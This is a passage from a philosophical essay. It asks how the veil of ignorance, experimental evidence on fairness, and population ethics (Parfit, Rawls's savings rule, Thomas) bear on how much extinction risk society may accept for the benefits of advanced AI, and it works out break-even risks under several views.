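The students worried about people going hungry, but they also thought a high floor would weaken the incentive to work, and many wanted to keep their chance of becoming rich. In North America the average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300, just above the $10,000 the researchers treated as the poverty line. In Poland it was nearly $20,000. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses because losing one would ruin them, but they don't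 spend everything they have to make the worst case slightly better.

The researchers tried to make Rawls's rule more attractive. In some experiments they lowered the floors and raised the top incomes in the practice problems. In others they credited each student with $40 and had the group choose how to distribute losses from it, since people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Only one group in the series chose Rawls's rule, so these changes can't have had much effect.

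The students clearly cared about gains above the minimum, which Rawls's second condition for maximin rules out. He could reply that they were dividing money and had no liberties to protect. He also came to accept that a reasonable liberal could replace the difference principle with a principle of raising well-being above a guaranteed minimum, though he still preferred the difference principle (1995 introduction, quoted on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, 2014).

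When applied to the AI gamble, the students' rule has the same two readings as maximin. Suppose the floor is a utility of 2, which the worse-off tenth in the build-or-forgo table already have without AI. If the floor must hold whatever happens, society can't build AI at any risk of extinction. If the floor applies to the expected utility of each position, it rules out building only when the risk is above 80%. Expected utility already rules out building above 52%, so the floor would make no difference. We can't infer from the students' votes which reading they would prefer, because nothing in the experiment could wipe out everybody's income at once.

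### Results that differ

Not every later experiment has found the same preference for a floor. *Decisions behind the veil* also tested the principle of fair equality of opportunity, and found wide support for both it and utilitarianism. Participants gave priority to utilitarianism, whereas Rawls ranked fair opportunity above even the difference principle.

An experiment described in Marginal Revolution's *+1 For the Veil of Ignorance* (2023) found that people behind a veil preferred inequality that favoured those at the top. Their positions then changed over five rounds. Those who landed at the top were content with the earlier choice, while those who landed at the bottom wanted more equality. This suggests that people may not stand by what they chose in ignorance.

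*Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews surveys as well as experiments with real payments. In these studies, many people reject even the principle that moving some income from a richer person to a poorer one improves a distribution. People also care a great deal about where income differences come from. A student may accept a gap that reflects longer hours but object to the same gap when it reflects an inheritance, and a table of incomes doesn't show the source of the gap.

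Choices behind a veil are also hard to interpret because a person can choose a high minimum out of fear for herself or concern for others. The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch separated these motives by comparing choices that affected only the chooser with choices behind a veil that also affected someone else. People gave more priority to the worst position when another person might end up in it. So at least some of the caution people show behind a veil probably comes from generosity, a motive that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi attributed to their hypothetical choosers.

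### Saving nine people or helping the worst-off

Two more recent sets of experiments seem to support opposite sides. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 people. The veil group first considered what they would want for themselves if they could turn out to be any of the people affected by a decision, then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma. A comparison group judged the ordinary version without doing this exercise first.

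*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes one of the dilemmas, in which a hospital is short of oxygen and taking one patient off it would save nine earthquake victims. The veil group imagined having a one-in-ten chance of being the patient and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of the victims. They were significantly more willing than the other participants to take the patient off oxygen. In another experiment, $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States, and the researchers carried out one randomly selected participant's decision with real money. The participants were American, and those in the veil group chose the Indian charity more often.

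Huang and colleagues tested whether the exercise affected people's choices simply by making them think about probabilities. They used a dilemma in which a self-driving car can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger, while a comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance. Both groups had to think about odds and other people's positions, but only the veil group imagined an equal chance of being each person. Afterwards, the veil group was more willing to approve of a car that saves the nine.

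These results are good evidence that the exercise makes people more impartial, but they don't favour Harsanyi over Rawls. In the oxygen case somebody dies whatever the hospital does, so maximin ranks the options equally. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of saving the nine, because then the second-worst-off person lives. Expected utility also favours saving the nine, since it gives a participant who might be any of the ten a 90% chance of surviving.

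Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023) gave people a choice on which the two rules do conflict. In five studies with 2,508 participants, each person played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four with an AI assistant. The other three players were computer bots, though in most of the studies participants thought they were human. Some positions produced many more trees than others. Participants chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players who were already doing well. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

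In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the disadvantaged than people who knew their position. The odds ratios were 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest studies, which had about 890 participants each. An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their position chose to help, about 72% of those behind the veil would.

The fifth study found no significant effect. It replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", although participants could still see charts of the harvests. With only 235 participants, it could have missed a modest effect. The result may also mean that the word "disadvantaged" contributed to the effect in the other studies, in which case they partly measured how people respond to a description.

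Weidinger and colleagues also examined why people chose as they did. In their first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2%. This probably overstates the role of fairness, because participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged is likely to call that fair. Still, the low figure for risk attitudes suggests that most participants weren't reasoning like Rawls's cautious, self-interested parties.

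The results of the two sets of experiments are therefore compatible, since a person who wants to be fair can save nine people instead of one and also help the player with the fewest trees. The AI gamble resembles both tasks because it puts lives at stake and offers the largest gains to people who are badly off. But the AI gamble could kill everyone, whereas every option in the oxygen case leaves somebody alive and nobody dies in the harvesting game.

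### From small payments to extinction

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have put people behind a veil and asked them about human extinction or any other AI catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes closest. Pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a race, and the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. Players who were behind were drawn to the unsafe option. Players could see both positions throughout the race, which a veil would have hidden.

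An experiment could ask people to state the highest extinction risk they would accept for the benefits of advanced AI, before they draw an age, a state of health and an income at random from the world's population. Their answers would be hypothetical, but they would show whether people choose a limit nearer to 0, 5% or 50%, and whether someone who draws an age of 70 then changes her limit.

We can't get that number from the existing experiments. In the practice problem above, the worst-off student gets $1.50 under Rawls's rule and $1.20 under Harsanyi's. Thirty cents is worth about as much to someone who has $1.20 as to someone who has $3.20, so a student who maximised the expected utility of her payment would have had almost no reason to want a floor. The students who chose one were presumably thinking about fairness, or imagining that the figures were real annual incomes. Their votes are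 useful evidence of which rules people approve of for dividing income, but they only weakly indicate what people would choose if their lives were at risk.

Rawls recommended maximin only for people without reliable probabilities, so tasks that state the odds don't test it under his conditions. A student who knew that 10% of households were in the lowest class could work out her expected payment, and Huang and colleagues told participants their exact chances. The group votes come closer to Rawls's conditions because the students hadn't seen the distributions, but they knew that the worst result would be a small payment. People deciding whether to risk extinction face both disputed odds and an intolerable outcome, so ambiguity aversion could also affect what they choose.

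### Can the participants be wrong?

Rawls and Harsanyi could disagree with the participants even if the experiment were perfect. Harsanyi thought people could make mistakes about risk, so a vote for a floor wouldn't have worried him much. Rawls could say that the students were not the parties he had in mind, because they knew their own talents and ambitions. One student, for example, objected to settling for an average income because he or she planned to make a great deal of money after age 50.

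*Cultural theory and political philosophy* makes the opposite criticism of Rawls. It attributes the caution of the people behind his veil to the cognitive biases of pessimism, ambiguity aversion and risk aversion. But we can call their caution a bias only if we already know how much caution is rational, which Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about.

Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, defend a more modest use of the results. They argue that if a veil reliably removes the influence of personal characteristics, a judgement that most people reach behind it has some evidence in its favour. The experiments so far only partly meet that standard. The preference for a floor appeared in three countries with very different governments, but other experiments found more support for plain utilitarianism or for inequality, and changing just two labels may have removed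 the effect in the harvesting game.

Experiments can also test the factual claims in a philosopher's argument. Rawls's argument from the strains of commitment depends on whether people would keep to an agreement after learning what they lose by it. In their second study, Weidinger and colleagues looked at participants who had benefited from a principle of helping the disadvantaged and then moved to a position where it would leave them without help. Of those who had chosen the principle behind the veil, 66% chose it again, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. This gives some support to Rawls's hope that fair terms can hold, but about a third of the veil group gave up the principle even though they stood to lose only help with harvesting trees.

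## Can the parties include people whose existence depends on the choice?

The students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments didn't know which income class they would draw from the bag, but each was certain to draw one. A choice about extinction also affects how many people will ever exist, because if AI kills everyone, nobody will be born afterwards.

Even a successful AI project would change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that delaying a conception by a split second would probably replace one person with another, because a different egg or sperm makes a different child. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. He thought that three centuries after a change in economic policy, perhaps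 nobody alive would have been born without it. Transformative AI would probably have this effect sooner, since it would change where people work and whom they meet. People who expected to live for centuries might also wait decades before having children.

Suppose Maya will be born in 2090 if society does not build advanced AI, and Leo will be born that year if society builds it and the project succeeds.

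| | Forgo | Build, and it succeeds | Build, and it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | live on | live on | die at once |
| Maya | is born | never exists | never exists |
| Leo | never exists | is born | never exists |

Anyone who lists the parties before society chooses has to leave out both Maya and Leo or risk including someone who will never live.

### Only people who are already alive

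The simplest list contains only people who are alive now. Earlier calculations, such as the one that gave a break-even risk of 52%, used this list. Everyone on it exists whatever society chooses, so the parties can ask how each option would turn out for each person.

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, describes a case that suggests this list is too short. Suppose we could live for a thousand years, but only by becoming unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. A party who could only be someone now alive, and who cared only about her own life, would probably agree to this. So would someone with a person-affecting view, who thinks that an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for somebody. Parfit calls that view deeply mistaken, because of what our successors could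 achieve over the next million or billion years, but he admits that it isn't obviously mistaken.

Living people may care about what happens after they die, and the parties can take this into account. But then the case against extinction depends on how much living people care. If they stopped caring, the parties would have no reason to object to Parfit's bargain.

### Rawls's savings rule

Rawls wanted the parties to respect the claims of later generations without bringing those generations into the original position. His parties are all contemporaries, but they don't know which generation they belong to, or whether their society is poor or rich.

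He found that this wasn't enough to make the parties save. They can't change whether earlier generations saved, so they could favour themselves by saving nothing. The difference principle doesn't help, because later generations can't do anything for the earliest and poorest generation. Applied across generations, it would require either no saving or too little to establish just institutions.

Rawls therefore added the assumptions that the parties care about their nearer descendants and that they must choose a saving rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They imagine themselves as fathers, and balance what they would put aside for their sons and grandsons against what they would feel entitled to claim from their own fathers and grandfathers. The resulting rule sets a low saving rate while a society is poor and higher rates as it gets richer. Once just institutions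 are secure, a society has to save only enough to maintain them.

The political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, objects that the first assumption is ad hoc. Rawls doesn't explain why the parties may care about their grandchildren but not about their neighbours. Caring about grandchildren also does little to prevent what the philosopher Brian Barry called "sleepers", policies that do no harm for several generations and then do great harm. Deploying an AI system that served people well for 150 years before turning on them would be a sleeper.

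Rawls's second assumption deals with sleepers much better. A party who might live 150 years after the system's launch has a selfish reason to want her ancestors to have been careful. The philosopher Jane English pointed out in 1977 that the parties don't need family feeling if they can't assume that the savings rule starts with them. Rawls relied on similar reasoning in his later work.

But the second assumption doesn't work for a gamble that could prevent later generations from existing. A party whose ancestors had saved nothing would be poor and could complain, but if they had gambled with extinction and lost, she would not exist to complain. Since she knows that she belongs to some generation, she knows that every earlier gamble of this kind succeeded. She would therefore be glad if her ancestors had taken every such gamble that promised to make her better off, and she has a selfish reason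 to limit only the risk her own generation takes. Rawls's rule can protect a generation from being impoverished or killed by its ancestors, but it assumes that there will be a next generation.

### Everyone who will ever exist

The parties could also include everyone who ever lives. Finneron-Burns sees no good reason to restrict them to a single generation when their agreement will affect every generation. Rawls thought such an assembly would stretch the imagination too far, but she replies that it is no harder to picture than people who don't know their own age or sex.

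More seriously, this list depends on what society chooses. If society forgoes AI, Maya is on it and Leo isn't. If society builds AI and the project fails, nobody born later is on it. So we can't write the list until we know the decision the parties are supposed to help us make. If we include Maya, we assume that society forgoes AI. If she then argues for building it, she is arguing for a world in which she never exists.

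Assuming that the parties exist also biases their choice. Parfit compares this to choosing a principle that would disadvantage women while knowing that one is a man. Some writers had argued that the veil gives a good answer to how many people there should be, because the parties would prefer a smaller population with better lives to a larger one with worse lives. Parfit replies that they would prefer this only because they are sure that they will exist.

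Parfit illustrates the problem by comparing two possible last generations. In the first, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the second, ten million suffer the same agony for fifty years minus a day. Parties who are certain to exist would choose the second, because each would suffer for one day less. Parfit concludes that a method that gives no weight to the number of victims can't be acceptable. The same parties would give no weight to the number of good lives, so they would prefer a world that ended after one very happy generation to one in which thousands of slightly less happy generations followed.

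Making the parties trustees for whoever comes to exist might avoid some of this. Finneron-Burns objects that trustees won't have to live under the principles they choose, so they may take risks with other people's lives that they would not take with their own. This objection isn't decisive, since a trustee can ask whether the people she represents could bear the result. A different problem is that if everyone dies, the trustee has failed no future people, because none will exist. Similarly, a lawyer who loses the money in a fund for a couple's future children has failed those children only if the couple go on to have them.

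### Does it matter which people they are?

The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman argued in 2007 that the veil solves part of the problem. A party who doesn't know her identity has no reason to favour a policy because it leads to the birth of one particular person. She wants her life to go well, whoever she turns out to be. If one policy leads to Maya's birth and another to Leo's, and Leo would live better, she prefers the second policy, even though it would be no better for Maya.

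In one of Parfit's cases, Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease that kills at forty, or wait two months and have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait, although conceiving now wouldn't be worse for the first child, whose life would be well worth living. On Reiman's argument, she should wait because a party who will be Clare's child, but doesn't know which one, would want her to.

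In the other case, any child that Sarah conceives will die at forty, so her only choice is whether to have such a child. Reiman's argument doesn't settle what she should do. A party who is sure of being Sarah's child has already assumed that Sarah has one. A party who isn't sure has to compare forty years of life with never existing, and the veil of ignorance doesn't help with that comparison.

Choosing between two AI policies that would lead to about the same number of births is like Clare's choice. If one policy would leave people in 2090 dependent on a system that nobody can correct, Reiman's parties can reject it, even though those people would owe their existence to it. Extinction is more like Sarah's choice, because the question is whether there will be any future people. Reiman's argument about which people exist therefore doesn't extend to whether anyone exists. He may not have meant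 it to, since Finneron-Burns cites him among those who would limit the parties to people who do or will exist, on the ground that only they have interests.

### People who might never exist

The remaining option is to include possible people and hide from the parties whether they will ever live. R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian philosopher, preferred this version. He thought nobody had justified letting the parties know that they exist while hiding everything else. He also gave little weight to complaints that such scenes are hard to picture. He anticipated the objection that parties from different generations can't change the past, but he attributed this problem to "the creakings of the stage machinery" and not to the logic of the argument.

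Barry doubted that it makes sense to choose principles for the benefit of people most of whom will never exist. Finneron-Burns answers that the parties' impartiality matters, not how many of them turn out to exist. A principle that was fair to women would still be fair if all the parties who agreed on it turned out to be men.

Parfit objects that the parties can't suppose, as Hare needs them to, that they might turn out never to exist. We can imagine a different history in which we were never born, but we can't suppose that this might be true of the actual history of the world, so we can't ask what it would be rational to choose on that supposition. A woman can pretend not to know whether she is rich or poor, because either could turn out to be true of her. But she couldn't find out, when the veil lifts, that she never existed.

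This is a strong objection to describing the choice in the first person, but perhaps not to the comparison Hare wanted. A trustee can act for a possible person without imagining that she herself might not exist. The lawyer with the fund for future children, for example, can consider the possibility that there won't be any. But she still needs to know whether it would be bad for a possible child never to be born, and how bad, and Parfit's objection doesn't answer that.

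The Israeli philosopher David Heyd agrees that taking the parties' existence for granted begs the question, but he thinks the parties have to know that they exist, even if they know nothing else about themselves. He therefore draws the more sweeping conclusion that they can't choose principles that affect who exists. If Heyd is right, the veil can help us decide how to share the benefits of AI among people who will exist anyway, but not whether to risk extinction.

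Even if the parties could reason about their own non-existence, they might make extreme choices. The philosopher Tim Mulgan thinks that very cautious parties might choose extinction to ensure that none of them has a life worse than nothing. If they wanted only the best chance of existing, they might choose the largest possible population, even if every life was barely worth living. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the view that such a world would be better than a smaller and much happier one. Finneron-Burns counts both results against Hare's version. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers argue that almost every credible theory of population leads to some form of the repugnant conclusion, which weakens the second objection.

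### Objections instead of a veil

Finneron-Burns concludes that the original position doesn't work for future people, whoever the parties are. She turns instead to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which has no veil of ignorance. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. People know who they are, and they can object to a principle because of what it would do to them. We then compare their objections with other people's objections to the alternatives.

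Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent billions of happy people from being born. It would end civilisation and the only intelligent life we know of. It could involve painful or early deaths for people alive at the time. It could also make them despair, because they would have no descendants and many of their projects would lose their point.

Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two. People who will never exist can't object to anything, so nobody owes them a justification. Scanlon's test counts only objections that people have on their own behalf, so it excludes impersonal reasons such as the loss of civilisation. She finds it hard to see why the end of intelligent life would matter if nobody was left to miss it.

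On Finneron-Burns's view, causing extinction is usually wrong, but only because of what it does to people who exist. Painlessly sterilising everyone would be wrong because it would violate their autonomy, even if they never found out. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, the extinction would not be wrong. Parfit's thousand-year bargain could meet these conditions. She adds that such an extinction might still be regrettable. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another, which leaves room for other values.

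In the AI gamble, a healthy woman of thirty can object to a principle that lets a company risk her life, and a man of the same age with a fatal disease can object to one that forbids the technology that might save him. Maya and Leo can't object to extinction, because if it happens they will never exist. Like a list of living parties, the test therefore leaves future people out of the case against extinction, but it gives a reason for doing so.

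Finneron-Burns thinks a future person can object to a policy that gives her a bad life, even if she would not have existed without it. Suppose Leo will exist only if an AI project succeeds. If the project left him in misery, he could complain about it, but if his life would have been wonderful, he couldn't complain about a failure that prevented it. Future people's complaints can therefore count against a bad future but never against having no future, which anyone who thinks good lives matter as well as bad ones will find lopsided.

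Parfit thinks that whether an act is wrong can depend on merely possible people. Clare and Sarah would treat their actual children in the same way, he argues, so if only Clare acts wrongly, it must be because of the healthier child she could have had instead. A follower of Scanlon might reply that the women differ in what they would have to give up, since Clare need only wait two months while Sarah would have to remain childless. That reply is reasonable for the two parents, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to care whether there will be future people at all.

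### How many people does justice require?

Rawls didn't set a target for population. He worried that if more capital makes a larger population possible, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being could require poor early generations to make heavy sacrifices for much richer descendants. His savings rule avoids this by aiming only at just institutions, which a small society can have as well as a large one.

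Finneron-Burns reaches a similar result with Scanlon's test. People in a vast, poor population could reject the policy that led to it, since their hardship would matter more than their ancestors' wish for a little extra. Parents could reject a duty to have as many happy children as possible, because pregnancy and childbirth are large sacrifices for anyone who doesn't want them. She thinks many population sizes between these extremes are permissible. She would even allow a government to limit births if the population would otherwise grow too large, perhaps by giving each couple an equal number of transferable permits. A society in which AI had cured ageing might have to consider such limits, since few people would die.

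A follower of Rawls could still argue that justice forbids extinction. Rawls says that principles of justice must be able to serve as a society's public charter "in perpetuity", and that everyone has a natural duty to uphold just institutions. A society that gambles with extinction risks destroying those institutions along with everyone who lives under them. But if the duty is to keep the institutions going for ever, people would also violate it if they all chose not to have children, and a state that enforced it would have to make some of them become parents. Rawls could hardly accept that, because he gave basic liberties priority. A more natural reading is that the duty is owed to whoever lives under the institutions, which again leaves open whether anyone must live under them at all.

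## What is a chance of never existing worth to someone behind the veil?

If possible people are among the parties, each of them has some chance of never existing, and we have to decide how good or bad that chance is. Thomas calls this the risky existential question in *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016). Suppose a couple may or may not have a daughter, Jill, who would have a happy life. How good for Jill is a 50% chance of that life and a 50% chance of never existing? The answer strongly affects what the veil implies about extinction.

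Parfit objected that nobody can suppose that she herself might turn out never to exist. Thomas avoids the problem by asking what is good for a person, without imagining a chooser. For readers who want a chooser, Thomas's later talk *The Multiverse and the Veil* suggests a guardian angel who wants the best for a client but doesn't know which person the client is. Like the lawyer with the fund for future children, the angel doesn't have to suppose that it might never exist.

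### An argument for the veil

Thomas also gives a reason for using a veil at all. Take three options whose results may depend on a coin toss.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Ann 10, Bob 2 | Ann 10, Bob 2 |
| Swap | Ann 10, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 10 |
| Together | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |

Fixed and Swap both guarantee that one person gets 10 and the other 2. If it doesn't matter who gets which, the two options are equally good. Swap and Together each give Ann a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 2, and the same goes for Bob. If only each person's own prospects matter, these two options are also equally good. Thomas's last principle covers options like Together, where everyone is sure to fare equally well. One such option is better than another if and only if it is better for each person.

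It follows that a society in which Ann has 10 and Bob has 2 is exactly as good as Together, and we can judge Together by asking how good an even chance of 10 or 2 is for one person. That is a choice behind a veil of ignorance with equal chances. The argument works for any finite number of people, and "never exists" can take the place of one of the numbers.

Diamond, who thought a coin toss fairer than handing Ann the prize, would say that Swap is better than Fixed. Thomas replies that Swap should then still be better if it gave each person slightly less, leaving them with 9.9 and 1.9. Society would then be choosing an option certain to produce a worse distribution. An egalitarian could object that Together is better than Swap because it always leaves Ann and Bob equal, and Thomas answers in much the same way. Neither reply will persuade someone who thinks fairness or equality is worth a small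 loss. But Thomas claims only to describe the reasons that come from what is good for individuals, and he allows that there may be others.

In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) prove a more general version of Harsanyi's result without assuming that anyone maximises expected utility. Each way of ranking one person's prospects leads to at most one way of ranking societies that fits their axioms. Expected utility leads to Harsanyi's formula when the population is fixed, Buchak's rule leads to extra weight for the worse off, and the most extreme version of her rule leads to maximin. So the argument supports Harsanyi's use of an equal chance of being each person, but it doesn't support his choice of expected utility over the other rules.

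A drawback of cautious rules in this framework is that what society should do for some people can depend on how well off others are, even when the choice doesn't affect those others. For example, under Buchak's formula with a *k* of 2, a society of four people with 1 each is better than one with 5, 0, 1 and 1. But if the last two people have 0 in both societies, the ranking reverses, and 5, 0, 0 and 0 is better than 1, 1, 0 and 0.

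Allowing for people who may never exist requires one more condition. If one prospect is better for Jill than another, it must remain better when we mix both with the same chance that she never exists. One obstacle to including possible people was that nobody could list the parties before knowing what society would choose. The condition removes this obstacle by letting us list everyone who might exist under any option. Adding a billion people who would never live under either of two options gives both the same extra chance of non-existence, so it can't change their ranking.

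### If never existing has a value

Rawls agreed that parties who know they exist would prefer average to total utilitarianism. They would rather live in a world of one person with a utility of 100 than one of a hundred people with a utility of 99 each. In 1975, the philosopher Gregory Kavka proposed removing this bias by giving each party an equal chance of being anyone who exists under either option and counting non-existence as 0. A party then has only a 1% chance of existing in the smaller world, so her expected utility there is 1 instead of 100, and she prefers the larger world.

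With these assumptions, the veil supports total utilitarianism. Both options have the same number of parties, so the option with the higher average utility across all of them, counting those who never exist as 0, also has the higher total. If non-existence has some other value *c*, the result is critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life makes the world better only if its utility is above *c*.

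Thomas thinks this approach handles some cases very well. Suppose a woman in early pregnancy can take a vitamin that would give her child, Jill, a very happy life instead of a mediocre one, but would lower the chance that Jill is born from 95.01% to 95%. Taking the vitamin is surely better for Jill. If the happy life has a utility of 10, the mediocre one 1 and non-existence 0, the vitamin raises Jill's expected utility from about 0.95 to 9.5.

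Counting non-existence as 0 is harder to accept in other cases. In one, a couple has a frozen embryo that would become Jill. They can incubate it, giving her a life at 10, or toss a coin to decide whether to do so. If non-existence counts as 0, the toss is worth only 5 to her, so a certain life at 6 would be better for her. Thomas and many others think the toss is no worse for Jill than incubating the embryo for certain, because if it is never incubated, nobody exists who has lost anything.

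Total utilitarianism also leads to the repugnant conclusion. From one person's point of view, this means that a small enough chance of a blissful life, with non-existence otherwise, is worse than a certain life that is barely worth living. If bliss is worth 100, the barely good life 1 and non-existence 0, any chance of bliss below 1% is worse. When we consider only cases where either I exist or nobody does, this sounds less repugnant than the original comparison of populations, but it is the same trade-off.

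Setting *c* above 1 avoids the conclusion, but then a life can be worth living and still be worse for the person than never existing. Thomas thinks this looks inconsistent. McCarthy and colleagues describe another way to avoid the conclusion, in which lives at levels between, say, −10 and 10 are neither better nor worse than non-existence. Adding people at those levels then makes the world neither better nor worse.

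### If it has no value

Many philosophers deny that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing, because they think the comparison makes no sense. But they still need a view about what a chance of existing is worth.

The strictest view is that two prospects are comparable only if they give the person the same chance of existing. This rules out the sensible judgement about the vitamin, because the two chances differ by a hundredth of a percentage point. Behind the veil, it makes options incomparable whenever their expected populations differ. Since almost any large policy changes the expected number of births, Thomas concludes that the view can't guide action.

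Suppose a coin toss determines whether Jill exists. Under one arrangement, she exists only if it lands heads, with a welfare level of 6. Under a second, she exists only if it lands tails, with a welfare level of 10. The second seems better for her, because she has the same chance of existing and would have a better life. But whichever way the coin lands, Jill exists under one arrangement and not under the other. If existence and non-existence are never comparable, it is hard to see what makes the second arrangement better.

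Thomas finds a different view the most intuitive for individuals. It judges a prospect by how good it is for Jill if she exists, and ignores the chance that she doesn't. The vitamin is then better for her, and tossing a coin over the embryo is exactly as good as incubating it. But behind the veil this view leads to a form of average utilitarianism, which ranks options by:

Expected total utility ÷ expected population

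Someone might try to recover total utilitarianism by multiplying the value of Jill's life by her chance of living it, while still denying that non-existence has a value. Thomas objects that this gives the wrong reasons. The calculation ranks a certain life at 6 above the coin toss for a life at 10. On heads, the certain life is worse for Jill by 4. Tails could make up for this only if living at 6 were better for her than not existing, which defenders of this view deny.

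Others separate what is good for Jill from what makes the world good. The philosopher John Broome accepts that Jill isn't better off for existing but thinks a world with her in it can still be better. Thomas shows that people who hold such a view can use a modified veil. Instead of the value to Jill, they use the value a world would have if Jill were the only person who could ever live in it. If they maximise the expectation of that value, they still arrive at critical-level utilitarianism.

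### Eighty billion future people

Now return to the AI gamble, with eight billion living people and the utilities from the build-or-forgo table. Suppose that 80 billion more people will live later unless extinction occurs. Each has a utility of 20 whether society builds AI now or forgoes it, because we assume that the benefits arrive later anyway. Forgoing therefore means giving up the technology for the present generation only. In billions, the totals are:

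Forgo: 8 × 9.2 + 80 × 20 = 1,673.6

Build, and it succeeds: 8 × 19 + 80 × 20 = 1,752

Build, and it fails: 0

| Who counts | Forgo | Build | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only living people | 9.2 | 19(1 − *p*) | 52% |
| Whoever exists, weighted by the chance of existing | 1,673.6 ÷ 88 | 1,752(1 − *p*) ÷ (88 − 80*p*) | 34% |
| All 88 billion, with non-existence as 0 | 1,673.6 ÷ 88 | 1,752(1 − *p*) ÷ 88 | 4.5% |

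The calculations behind 34% and 4.5% differ only in what they divide the value of building by. If non-existence counts as 0, a party divides by 88 billion, because she is equally likely to fill any of 88 billion places whether or not the project succeeds, and failure leaves all of them at 0. If she is certain to exist, she divides by the expected population. To calculate it, she multiplies the chance of failure by the 80 billion people who would never exist if the project failed, then subtracts the result from 88 billion.

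Thomas's talk illustrates this average by treating each equally likely event as a separate branch of the universe and asking how people fare across all the branches. If the risk is one in three, two branches have 88 billion people each, and one has the eight billion who are killed. The total utility is 3,504 billion among 184 billion people, or 19.04 each, slightly more than the 19.02 that forgoing provides. The branch in which everyone is killed lowers the average very little because it contains so few people.

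At the break-even risk of 34%, a party who is certain to exist has only a 4.5% chance of being killed by the AI. The party who might not exist accepts the same 4.5% chance of ending up with 0, but for her, extinction almost always means never being born.

On the strictest view, there is no break-even risk. Any chance of extinction above zero, even one in a trillion, lowers the expected population, so building advanced AI and forgoing it become incomparable.

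If lives between −10 and 10 are neither better nor worse than non-existence, the break-even risk is a range instead of a single figure. With a critical level of *c*, it is 78.4 ÷ (1,752 − 80*c*), which is 3.1% when *c* is −10 and 8.2% when *c* is 10. Building is better at risks below 3.1%, forgoing is better above 8.2%, and neither is better in between.

### What the figures depend on

The assumptions about the future matter at least as much as the choice between total and average utility.

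| Assumption about the future | Total utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion people with 20 each | 4.5% | 34% |
| 800 billion people with 20 each | 0.5% | 33% |
| 80 billion people with 5 each | 14% | 65% |
| 80 billion people with 9.2 each if society forgoes AI, 20 if it succeeds | 54% | 93% |

Counting future people lowers the acceptable risk so much because, when the benefits will arrive later anyway, only the present generation gains from building now, while extinction also prevents every later generation from existing. If forgoing AI meant that nobody ever had the benefits, future people would also have a lot to gain from building it, and maximising total utility would allow a 54% risk, slightly more than when only the living count.

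The example also assumes that the later route is safe. Suppose it carries a 3% risk of extinction after everyone now alive has died. The limit on total utility then rises from 4.5% to about 7.2%, because waiting no longer guarantees that future people will live.

On the total view, the break-even risk keeps falling as the future gets larger. With the 10²⁰ future people Thomas mentions, at 20 each, it would be about one in 25 billion. A party who maximises expected utility would then be almost as strict as one who uses maximin to rule out any risk of extinction, though for a different reason. On the average view, the size of the future hardly matters, and the break-even risk never falls below about 33%.

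Caution about risk also matters much less here than it did for living people. Buchak's rule with a *k* of 2 lowered their limit from 52% to 32%. With 88 billion parties and non-existence valued at 0, the same rule lowers the limit only from 4.5% to 4.4%. A cautious party fears extinction more, but she also dislikes the chance of being one of the relatively few people who go without AI if society forgoes it.

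In all these figures, being killed and never being born both count as 0, so they are treated as equally bad. Someone could reasonably think that a thirty-year-old who is killed loses something that a person who was never conceived does not. On the total view, this amounts to choosing a higher *c*, which raises the limit above 4.5%. If *c* is 20, future people have nothing at stake and the limit is 52% again.

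### Which average?

Average utilitarianism has serious problems, though it might look like a compromise between counting only the living and counting everyone equally. If future people had 5 each, it would accept a 65% risk of extinction, which is more than it would accept if there were no future people to consider. Lives at 5 are worth living in this example, since even the worse-off tenth, at 2, value their lives. But 5 is below the average for living people, so a party who is certain to exist would prefer fewer such lives.

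On the average view, the limit also depends on people who have already died, whom nobody can help or harm. Suppose 100 billion people have lived and died with a utility of 5 each. Including them lowers the limit from 34% to 9.5%, because they pull the average down and later lives at 20 then improve on it more. On the total view, the limit stays at 4.5%, because the dead add the same amount to both sides of the comparison. This seems to be a problem for the average view, since whether we should risk extinction surely can't depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

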